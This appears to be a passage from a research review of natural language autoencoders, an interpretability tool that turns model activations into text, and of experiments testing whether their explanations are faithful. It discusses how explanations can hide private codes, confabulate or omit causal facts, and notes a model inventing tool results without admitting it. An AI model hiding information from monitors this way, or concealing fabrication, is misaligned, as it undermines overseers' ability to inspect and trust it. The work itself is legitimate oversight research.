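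The warm start and the KL penalty both discourage a private code, because the warm start gives words their usual meanings and the penalty discourages strange text. But the verbalizer could still hide a code in ordinary prose. Suppose a text has 20 places where the warm-started verbalizer would be equally likely to use either of two phrasings. The trained verbalizer could choose between them according to the activation, and so pass on 20 extra bits without making the text harder to read.

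For these hidden bits, the usual penalty does act like a rate. Each choice between two equally likely phrasings adds 0.69 nats, so 20 choices add 13.9 nats. At an effective weight of 0.0002, that adds about 0.003 to the loss, so the hidden code would lower the total loss if it reduced the squared error by more than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen hidden codes take over after a warm start, but think they probably would under enough optimisation.

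Input inversion means that the verbalizer works out the original text from the activation and copies it. This would help reconstruction a great deal, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's first layers and would compute nearly the same activation from the same words. Chalnev notes that the objective rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and that repeating the prompt would be a trivial way to do this. The copied text would be readable and true, but researchers already have the original text and want to know what the model computed from it.

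Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that their NLAs quote some of the original text directly, but note that the explanations can't copy all of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the original texts are longer. But an activation may depend mostly on the last few words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, so copying one short phrase could achieve much of what a complete explanation does.

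The standard NLA's explanations copied little of the original text, sharing a run of 2.8 tokens with it on average. In a variant whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, the average shared run was 11.2 tokens, and the FVE was about 0.8. The KL penalty may do little to prevent such copying, because the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start often quote the original text.

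## Testing which parts of the text the reconstructor uses

A good FVE shows that the reconstructor gets information from the explanation, but not which words supply it. To find out, researchers adapt the shuffled-code test by changing parts of the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

### Matching explanations to activations

The retrieval test in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* shows that the reconstructor uses the text. A reconstructor that ignored the text would produce the same vector every time and pick out the right activation once in 1,000 cases. The paper's reconstructor picked out the right one in 95.7 percent of cases and had it among the nearest five in 99.1 percent.

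Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into a lower bound on the information in the text. Before anyone reads the text, the uncertainty about which of the $M = 1000$ activations it describes is $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. If the guesses are wrong with probability $p = 0.043$, the uncertainty that remains is at most

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + p\log_2(M-1).$$

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is 0.256 bits. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other 999 activations is correct when the guess is wrong, and it adds 0.428 bits. The text therefore carries at least $9.97 - 0.68$, or about 9.3 bits (the 6.4 nats given earlier).

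The true figure could be much higher than 9.3 bits, because a test with a pool of 1,000 cannot measure more than 9.97. But 9.3 bits is very little for a text of up to 128 tokens. It is enough to separate about 620 equally likely cases, and a text could separate 900 by naming one of 30 topics and one of 30 final words, even if everything else in it were wrong. In one of Chalnev's examples, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the text describes Sarah giving away marbles. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a sentence can identify a state without explaining what that state does, and the reconstructor only needs the text to identify the state.

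In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a similar check on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is a rescaled cosine similarity, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated one. The reconstructor scored 0.84 when given the explanations but only 0.27 when given the original text, although that text had produced the activation. It has apparently become specialised for explanations. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor, which they trained on the last 12 tokens of the original text, recovered much more of the activation from ordinary text.

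### Rewording, shuffling and masking

If the verbalizer hid information in its choice of phrasing, rewording the explanation would destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or summarising the text in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also removed content.

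Dingeto made a wider range of changes to the released Qwen explanations:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Nearly all of the score depends on the content words, but a list of them in random order is not enough, so the reconstructor seems to need them arranged in phrases. The last two results may exaggerate this, because a shuffled or masked text is unlike anything the reconstructor saw in training. Replacing a VAE's code with zeros has the same drawback.

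These tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing, but they cannot detect a code in the meaning. If the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog", as in the earlier example, a paraphrase might change "cat" to "feline", which the reconstructor could still decode as a dog. Finding such a code requires changing the claims themselves.

### Deleting single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and to judge whether the source text supported each one. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured the increase in squared error.

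Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, an explanation might cite a particular chronicle of Korean history when the text is about Korean historical records but never mentions that chronicle. The claim is false, but it still gives the reconstructor information about the text's topic.

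The differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts. If deleting a claim raises the error, the claim is therefore somewhat more likely to be true, but the test is too weak to separate true claims from false ones.

### Flipping single claims

Deleting a claim removes both its subject and its specific content. Dingeto's audit separates the two by changing only the specific content:

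1. A language model picks out the salient specific claims in an explanation.
2. A second prompt changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the text alone.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from both versions.
4. The claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a threshold.

Of 1,517 claims, 4.2 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 percent (about 32 claims) at 0.05, and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

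The result depends heavily on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent for the model used for the final figures. The weaker model often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often. Random variation is a smaller concern, since 95 percent of the score changes that carried no grounding signal were below 0.017.

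Dingeto treats the 2 percent as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate control, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5 percent, which is still small.

Repetition could also hide grounding. In one explanation that Bazzani and Mossing print, the last paragraph contains "the awareness of" four times. If an audit changed only one copy, the reconstructor could still use the other three. A stricter audit would change every copy of a claim at once.

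The deletion and flip results are consistent if the reconstructor relies more on the kind of thing a claim mentions than on the particular thing. In Chalnev's example, changing "Sarah" to "Jane" would still leave a girl giving away marbles, a scene close to the original. Deleting the whole claim would remove the scene. A false name can therefore help reconstruction, even though another false name would help just as much.

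### False claims that the reconstructor depends on

A grounded claim can be false. Dingeto showed this with small language models trained on synthetic stories, where the content of every story is known exactly. Each story names a person, a place and an object, then an activity and something the person finds. Dingeto took the activation before the activity appeared, so it could not contain the activity or what the person finds.

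In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass and later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94. The table lists each claim in the explanation and how far the score fell when Dingeto changed it.

| Item | Story | Explanation | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
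| Thing found | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied most on a false claim about an event that had not happened yet, and it barely used the only true claim. The word "paint" must have been a code for something else in the activation. Codes like this appeared in all five runs of standard training.

To check that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor. For the items that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse at reading the explanations.

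These were very small models with fixed vocabularies, so the result shows that private codes can arise, but not that they are common in large NLAs. Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors on two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family worked as well on the explanations as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the original pair shares some private conventions.

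### Adding a true sentence

Another test adds information to the explanation instead of removing it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked whether the reconstructor can use the fact that a user's opinion changed the target model's answer. Sood asked the target model each question with and without a stated opinion and counted it as swayed if its answer moved towards the opinion, which happened in 47 percent of trials.

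Sood then took 200 explanations from each of two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, and rebuilt the activation from four versions of each:

- the original explanation
- the explanation plus a true sentence about whether the opinion had swayed the model
- the explanation plus the opposite, false sentence
- the explanation plus an unrelated sentence of similar length

The true sentence helped no more than the false one, and both gave worse reconstructions than the unrelated sentence. The reconstructor therefore reacted to the subject of the added sentence but not to whether it was true.

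Sood suggests that reporting whether an opinion had changed an answer never helped reconstruction, so training never rewarded it. The test can't establish this on its own. If the verbalizer never reported this fact, the reconstructor couldn't have learned what such a sentence implies about the activation. It would ignore the sentence even if the fact could improve reconstruction, and training would then not reward the verbalizer for writing it. Comparing a new reconstructor trained on explanations with the true sentence added to another trained on explanations with randomly chosen sentences added would show whether the fact helps reconstruction.

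### Training with irrelevant or false descriptions

The warm start gives words their usual meanings, so an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested what happens when its descriptions are wrong. The experiment used Anthropic's released training code and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. With normal descriptions written by Claude, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the first variation, the experimenters added the same sentence to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation, and it uses up some of the 150 available tokens.

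The KL penalty discourages a change like this because the reference model always writes the sentence. If the reference left the sentence out once in 1,000 texts, never writing it would add 6.9 nats to the penalty. At the effective weight of 0.0002 estimated earlier for Bazzani and Mossing's runs, this would add only 0.0014 to the loss, so even a small gain from using the space better would outweigh it.

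A second variation made the irrelevant material harder to separate by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing the pattern of a list to Carthaginian merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6 percent did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

The third variation used false descriptions. Claude identified the features a model would need to predict the next words and wrote related statements that were entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But it still correctly quoted the final words of nearly every text, including the last word of this advertisement, "wheat".

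The experimenters trained an NLA from these descriptions and used Claude Opus 4.8 to score the claims in its explanations of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the source text, since nobody fully knows what the model was computing.

| Measure | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
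| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions led to a much lower FVE at first, but reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference without making the explanations true. The KL penalty may have helped keep them false, since its reference model was a verbalizer that had learned to write false descriptions. Denamganaï cites the result as a case where explanations allow good reconstruction without being true.

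One possible reason is that a few correct details are enough. One text about exercise broke off mid-word at "exer", and both NLAs wrote about exercise and quoted "exer" correctly. The NLA with normal descriptions described the text as rehabilitation marketing, which was partly right, and the other wrongly described it as a book. If most explanations from the second NLA also quote the final word, the judge must have given little credit for correct quotations inside false claims. The 0.7 percent figure would then understate how much accurate information the explanations contain.

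A side experiment supports this explanation. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each normal description, the one about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph from finished explanations badly damaged reconstruction, while deleting the other two made little difference. The two results support each other. A newly trained NLA could have moved information from the missing paragraphs into the last one, but deleting text from a finished explanation cannot move information this way.

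The emphasis on the final token comes partly from the warm start, because Anthropic's prompt requires the last feature to describe the very end of the text. But the activation itself probably depends heavily on recent words, since Bazzani and Mossing got an FVE of 0.64 from the last 12 tokens.

The other possible reason is that the false claims are informative. Claude may choose different falsehoods for different texts, and the reconstructor could learn this pattern. Dingeto's story about Mia shows that this can happen in a small model. Flipping claims in the NLA with false descriptions would help separate the two explanations. If the false claims carry the information, changing them should lower the score, but if the quoted final words carry it, only changing those words should lower it.

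### Does confabulation increase during training?

Published results differ on whether confabulation falls as training continues. One might expect it to fall, because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

| Study | Target models | What the judge counted | Result over reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Verifiably false claims about the text | Roughly flat |
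| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | More confabulation |
| False-description experiment, normal version | Qwen2.5-7B | Plausible claims, with partial credit | Fewer plausible claims, from 21% to 7.6% |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Correct claims, as a share of those graded correct or incorrect | More accurate in the first 100 iterations |

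Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions. If an explanation says that a Korean language event takes place at a particular university, but the text names no university, Lek and colleagues would count the claim as unsupported. A judge looking for verifiably false claims might not count it, because the text doesn't contradict it. If training mainly adds invented details of this kind, the measure of unsupported claims can rise while the measure of false claims stays flat.

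Writing quality can also affect the scores. The judge in the false-description experiment gave nonsensical claims a score of 0, so garbled writing lowered the share of plausible claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

The strongest numbers from Lek and colleagues also partly reflect bad writing. They report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and a "confabulation index" for their three models. The index averages two ratios, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its value at the start of reinforcement learning. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to roughly 1.4 to 1.6, so they at least roughly doubled. The share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to near 80 percent, a relative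 increase of no more than about a sixth. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from writing defects, although the claims also got worse.

The models and the amount of training also differ. Lek and colleagues followed their models for 1,600 updates, while Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 iterations and saw the shared improvement in the first 100. A verbalizer that has barely learned to read activations could become more accurate at first and then invent more detail. But this can't explain everything, because the Claude NLAs stayed flat throughout.

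The judges are another source of uncertainty, because all four studies used language models to grade claims and Sood found that such a judge could miss an obvious signal. Sood planted the same unusual word in every explanation from a swayed model and in none of the others. Asked to pick the swayed explanation from each pair, the judge was right only 43.0 percent of the time for one NLA and 70.5 percent for the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. Checking a claim against a source text is a different and probably easier task, but possible judge error is still a reason for caution about small changes between checkpoints.

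For small open models trained with the standard method, the evidence favours an increase, since two groups using different judges found one on Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues largely avoided the increase with a different reward, called Flow-NLA, so better reconstruction does not have to cause it. For the Claude models, the only evidence is the flat trend. Scoring one series of checkpoints with both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

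Training quickly removed the Carthage sentence, which was the same every time, but false details survive. A false detail usually fits the topic, so deleting it would remove something useful. Replacing it with the correct detail would help only if the activation contained that detail and the reconstructor could use it. According to *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, most named entities in explanations of Qwen3.6-27B are false, and adding a reward for correct words changed which words carried the information but did not move the reconstructions to a different region.

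### Is this partial collapse?

To answer this, we can divide an explanation into its gist $g$, such as the topic, the type of text and the final words, and its details $d$, such as names and numbers. The information in the explanation then splits into two parts:

$$I(h;z) = I(h;g) + I(h;d\,|\,g).$$

The retrieval test rules out full collapse, in which both parts would be zero. Under selective collapse of the details, the second part would be close to zero. The verbalizer would generate a name much as an ordinary language model would when writing about the same topic, so the name would add little or no information about the activation beyond the topic.

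The flip audit supports this for the reconstructor, since changing a specific claim rarely affected the result. There is also some evidence for the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that false claims were less likely than true ones to recur from token to token, as one would expect if the verbalizer were making up many of the false details afresh each time.

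A missing detail has been lost only if the activation contained it. Dingeto trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property directly from the activation. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered specific facts only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the gist. Many of the missing details were therefore probably not in the activation, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. The words that fill their place are like the spare dimensions of a VAE with a larger code than it needs, except that a reader can easily mistake the words for information.

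Sood's case is closer to harmful collapse. A linear probe on the activation predicted whether an opinion had changed the model's answer better than a classifier given the explanations did. Some of that information was therefore available to the verbalizer but missing from the text. It may be missing because it hardly changes the best reconstruction, or because the verbalizer and reconstructor never learned to use words for it.

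"Selective collapse" therefore reasonably describes some of the details, but not the explanation as a whole. One could measure its extent by sampling many explanations of the same activation. If the names vary as much between those samples as between explanations of different activations with the same topic, they carry almost no information beyond the topic.

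## Testing whether the text reports what is in the activation

Even if the reconstructor depends on a claim, the claim may not describe anything the target model computed. The verbalizer is a capable language model and can write fluent claims that don't come from its input. If its explanation of an activation from the end of "4 * 7 = " mentions 28, it may be writing 28 in many explanations of arithmetic, whatever the activation. It may have found 4, 7 and a multiplication sign in the activation and worked out the product itself. Or the activation may have contained 28 because the target model had already computed it.

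The verbalizer's claims can come from habit, inference or reading. Habit is fairly easy to detect because it produces the same claims when the verbalizer gets the wrong activation. Inference is much harder to rule out because an inferred claim also depends on the activation.

### Training on correct and random pairs

The comparison that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to choose the activation's scale is also a direct test for habit. It measures how much higher the verbalizer's final loss is after training on randomly matched descriptions than after training on correct ones,

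$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}.$$

With random pairs, the verbalizer can learn only what descriptions look like in general, so its loss on new data can't fall below the entropy $H(z)$. With correct pairs, the limit is $H(z|h)$. These limits differ by the mutual information $I(h;z)$, which is the information that the activation provides about the description. If the run with random pairs reaches its limit, $\Delta$ is a lower bound on $I(h;z)$. For example, losses of 2.4 and 2.0 nats per token over 150 tokens would give a gap of 60 nats.

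The best scale was large, roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths in a big corpus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it. They call the test imperfect because a large scale also shifts the loss at the start of training.

A clear gap rules out a verbalizer that ignores the activation entirely. But the gap covers only the supervised stage, and it is a total for the whole description. The topic and the last few words could account for all 60 nats even if the names didn't depend on the activation.

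The same swap would be more informative if it were done on a finished verbalizer and measured one word at a time. Suppose the verbalizer gives the name of a Korean king a probability of 0.10 with the right activation and 0.09 with an activation from another text on Korean history. The right activation contributes only 0.1 nats to the choice of name. If the word "Korean" has a probability of 0.6 with the right activation and 0.01 with an activation from a text about cooking, the right activation contributes 4.1 nats.

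### Models that ignored the question

A verbalizer with two inputs can use one and ignore the other. Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer a question about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several from Claude Opus 4.6. They first trained some of these on PastLens, a task in which the model receives an activation and reproduces up to 50 of the tokens that came before it. They then trained all of them on question answering.

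On a test about hints in multiple-choice questions, the models trained on two or three million PastLens examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Later training had not overridden this earlier habit. The models resemble a conditional generator that ignores its condition, where the condition is the question. The result doesn't show that they ignored the activation, since they would need it to reproduce the text.

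An NLA always gets the same prompt, so it can't fail this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the fixed prompt as an advantage, because a question gives the model a cue to invent a plausible answer. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Rewording a question also shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent.

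### What a probe finds and the text leaves out

A linear probe can show whether a fact was available to the verbalizer. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained probes for six yes-or-no questions and had GPT-5 answer the same questions from the explanations. The table gives accuracy for activations at the final token. Guessing would give about 50 percent on an evenly split task.

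| Question | Probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The comparison favours the probes, which learn each question from labelled examples. The verbalizer has 128 tokens for everything in the activation and isn't given the questions GPT-5 will have to answer. A low score may therefore mean only that its text covered something else. The result for language also reflects training on English alone. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5 percent.

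Arithmetic provides clearer evidence of habit. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", with 50 examples at each level of difficulty. The explanations contained the exact answer 46 percent of the time when it had one digit, but never when it had two or three. Most contained numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15 regardless of the answer.

A probe at the same position identified the first digit of every two-digit answer, so the digit was in the activation. The explanations contained it 52 percent of the time, but some of those matches must be due to chance, because the verbalizer often writes numbers that begin with 1 or 5.

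A correct answer would have been harder to interpret. Chalnev warns that if a verbalizer recovers the problem from the activation, it might solve the problem while writing the explanation, so nobody could tell whether the target model had already solved it.

### Whose knowledge is in the text?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verbalizers report the target model's knowledge or their own. It studied two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations.

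The activations were unnecessary for answering standard factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64 percent correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent. Llama 3.1 also scored 64 percent when given only the original text and the question.

Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. LIT gave the right country of origin 72 percent of the time when the facts matched what the person's name suggested, but only 3 percent of the time when the facts were shuffled between people. When the facts were pure fantasy, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The verbalizer had apparently recovered the name and guessed the other facts from it.

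They also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had learned the fantasy facts and a target model that had not. LIT's answers were right 27 percent of the time on average, compared with 24 percent when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of both figures. But a verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have done much better when the target had learned the facts.

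Neither method trains on reconstruction, so the results don't carry over directly to NLAs, but they do reveal a gap in most NLA tests. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and shares nearly all its knowledge, so a true claim about the world could come from the target's activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Denamganaï acknowledges that his experiments don't distinguish between these sources.

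### Why reconstruction can't certify what a reader learns

Better reconstruction might seem to make such tests unnecessary, since the reconstructor has to get its information from the text. Denamganaï's relabelling argument, of which the earlier swap of "cat" and "dog" is a simple case, shows why it doesn't. Suppose the verbalizer writes $z$ and the reconstructor turns it into $R(z)$. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, so that different texts always stay different. A second NLA writes $\sigma(z)$ instead, and its reconstructor undoes the change first:

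$$R'(y) = R\big(\sigma^{-1}(y)\big), \qquad R'\big(\sigma(z)\big) = R(z).$$

The two NLAs produce identical reconstructions for every activation, so any score based on those reconstructions is the same for both. But a person who reads the texts in the ordinary way sees entirely different claims. If the relabelling is random, the relabelled explanations are random text and a reader learns nothing from them. So no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

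This argument is only about what the score can prove. In practice, the warm start and KL penalty favour ordinary meanings, and among real NLAs a higher FVE might still go with more useful text. But FVE and usefulness can also diverge in real training. The NLA trained on false descriptions had almost the same FVE as the normal one but made far fewer plausible claims. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations became less useful for dating old books after the first 100 iterations, while reconstruction kept improving. Mentions of a plausible method for solving mathematics problems followed the same pattern.

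### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï therefore measured directly what a reader can learn, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for.
2. The same model edits this account into as many as eight rivals. Each changes one or two claims to something absent from the conversation, for example "trademark" to "copyright".
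3. A second language model, the judge, reads an explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and picks the account that fits it best.
4. The score $A$ is the average share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half.

A judge may do better than chance without any evidence, because all the rivals are edits of the same account. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the explanation of another conversation, which gives a baseline $A_0$, and reported

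$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The test used 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with a wrong one, a gain of 12 percent. The last column uses a paraphrase of the right explanation, so that its wording no longer matches that of the wrong ones.

| Evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
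| Explanation, Qwen | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation, Gemma | 26% | 25% |
| Linear probe on the activation, Qwen | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| Transcript, Qwen | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The judge did much better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. For Qwen, it scored 0.857, against a baseline close to 0.5. So the explanations show which conversation an activation came from but help little in choosing between similar accounts of it.

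The gap between explanation and transcript doesn't measure how much the verbalizer left out, because some details may never have been in the activation, which comes from a single token. The probe's gain with paraphrased accounts was too small to distinguish from zero, which also suggests that the activation lacked those details, although this was a general probe that predicted a summary vector of the text. The transcript's result was also near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge reading the transcript had rejected.

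An explanation could never have beaten the transcript here. If the transcript settles whether an account is true, write that truth value as $Y$ and the transcript as $T$. Each processing step can only lose information, so

$$I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T).$$

An overseer can learn something new from an NLA only about facts that can't be determined from the transcript, such as why the model gave a particular answer.

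### Did a hint change the answer?

Denamganaï's second test uses such a fact. The target model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option D. If the model switches to D, the hint caused the answer. In a control case, the hint names the option the model had already chosen. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the matching letter, so the two cases can be told apart only by checking the run without the hint.

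None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. To test whether the activation just before the answer contained information about the hint, Denamganaï trained a linear probe on it. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the probe reached an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. An AUC of 0.73 means that the probe ranks a random case where the hint mattered above a random control 73 percent of the time.

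The 0.73 should be interpreted with care, because anyone who knows the right answers can score higher without looking at the model. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints often pointed to the right one. Guessing on that basis gives an AUC of 0.82. Denamganaï therefore ran a further test using only questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where this shortcut doesn't work. The probe's AUC there was 0.84, although with few examples the plausible range was 0.67 to 0.96. Reading the explanations did not help the judges on these questions.

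The test shows that explanations can omit information that a probe finds, even when that information caused an answer. It covers only one position in the text, which Denamganaï chose because the probe did best there, and explanations at other positions might mention a hint. Sood similarly found that a probe predicted the effect of user opinions better than a classifier that read the explanations did.

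Bazzani and Mossing offer another possible reason. In their hint test on Qwen3-8B, a judge read explanations to decide whether a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. Scores improved during the first 100 training iterations and then stayed flat, so Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this as a general explanation, though the two tests used different models and hints.

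### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state, by saying when it occurs, from characterising it, by saying what it does. One sentence can do both, for example by linking a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adding that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identification. If someone replaced the characterisation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction would change only as much as the new words moved the vector.

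Šekrst and Geld argue that testing the second half requires an intervention, and they use an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as a template. When researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas became active before the model gave the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced that feature with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented the state, the swap should not have had this effect.

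Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of intervention with NLAs. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break mentioned rabbits. They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

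That change may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the effect was fragile and did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

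Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out states that affect behaviour. They object that the state could represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards, since steering would affect each in the same way. They propose using the method routinely to test claims about what a state does. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the claim stays unverified. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

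### Knowledge the model doesn't state when asked

Several results suggest that NLAs report something real about activations. Bazzani and Mossing chose three facts that could help a model predict text but that Qwen3-8B is poor at stating when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period of an old book and the native language of an essay's writer. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen then answered 32 wordings of each question, once from the document and once from explanations of four to eight randomly chosen activations. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

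The verbalizer saw only activations, so the useful information in its explanations must have come from them. The verbalizer therefore wasn't writing purely from habit, and its explanations can be more useful to a reader than the original text. The explanations can't contain more information about the author than the text does, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations must have made information already in the text easier for Qwen to use.

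The test can't show that Qwen's activation already encoded the author's age or the book's period. The activation might encode only the old-fashioned vocabulary, from which the verbalizer inferred the century. The verbalizer may have learned to make such inferences from its training on descriptions by Claude. A useful control would be to train a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions directly from the text. If those descriptions helped just as much, reading activations would have no advantage for these questions.

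Secret words provide a stricter test, because the model learned the answer in training and the text doesn't contain it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that had learned to hint at a word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models but still stated the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

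Copying the text can't explain this. A verbalizer could still guess "moon" from a hint about tides, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared in explanations most often at the start of the model's turn, before it had written any hints. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. This should remove much of what both models take from the text, but the explanations still revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models.

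This is good evidence that NLAs get information from activations, since the secret came from neither the text nor the verbalizer's training. But a single word that training has made a model represent constantly may be far easier to find than a reason for one decision.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal that a model has made something up. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept cases where it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some explanations used phrases such as "mock license records". When the transcript contained no invention, the judge wrongly reported one only about 1 percent of the time. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

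### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

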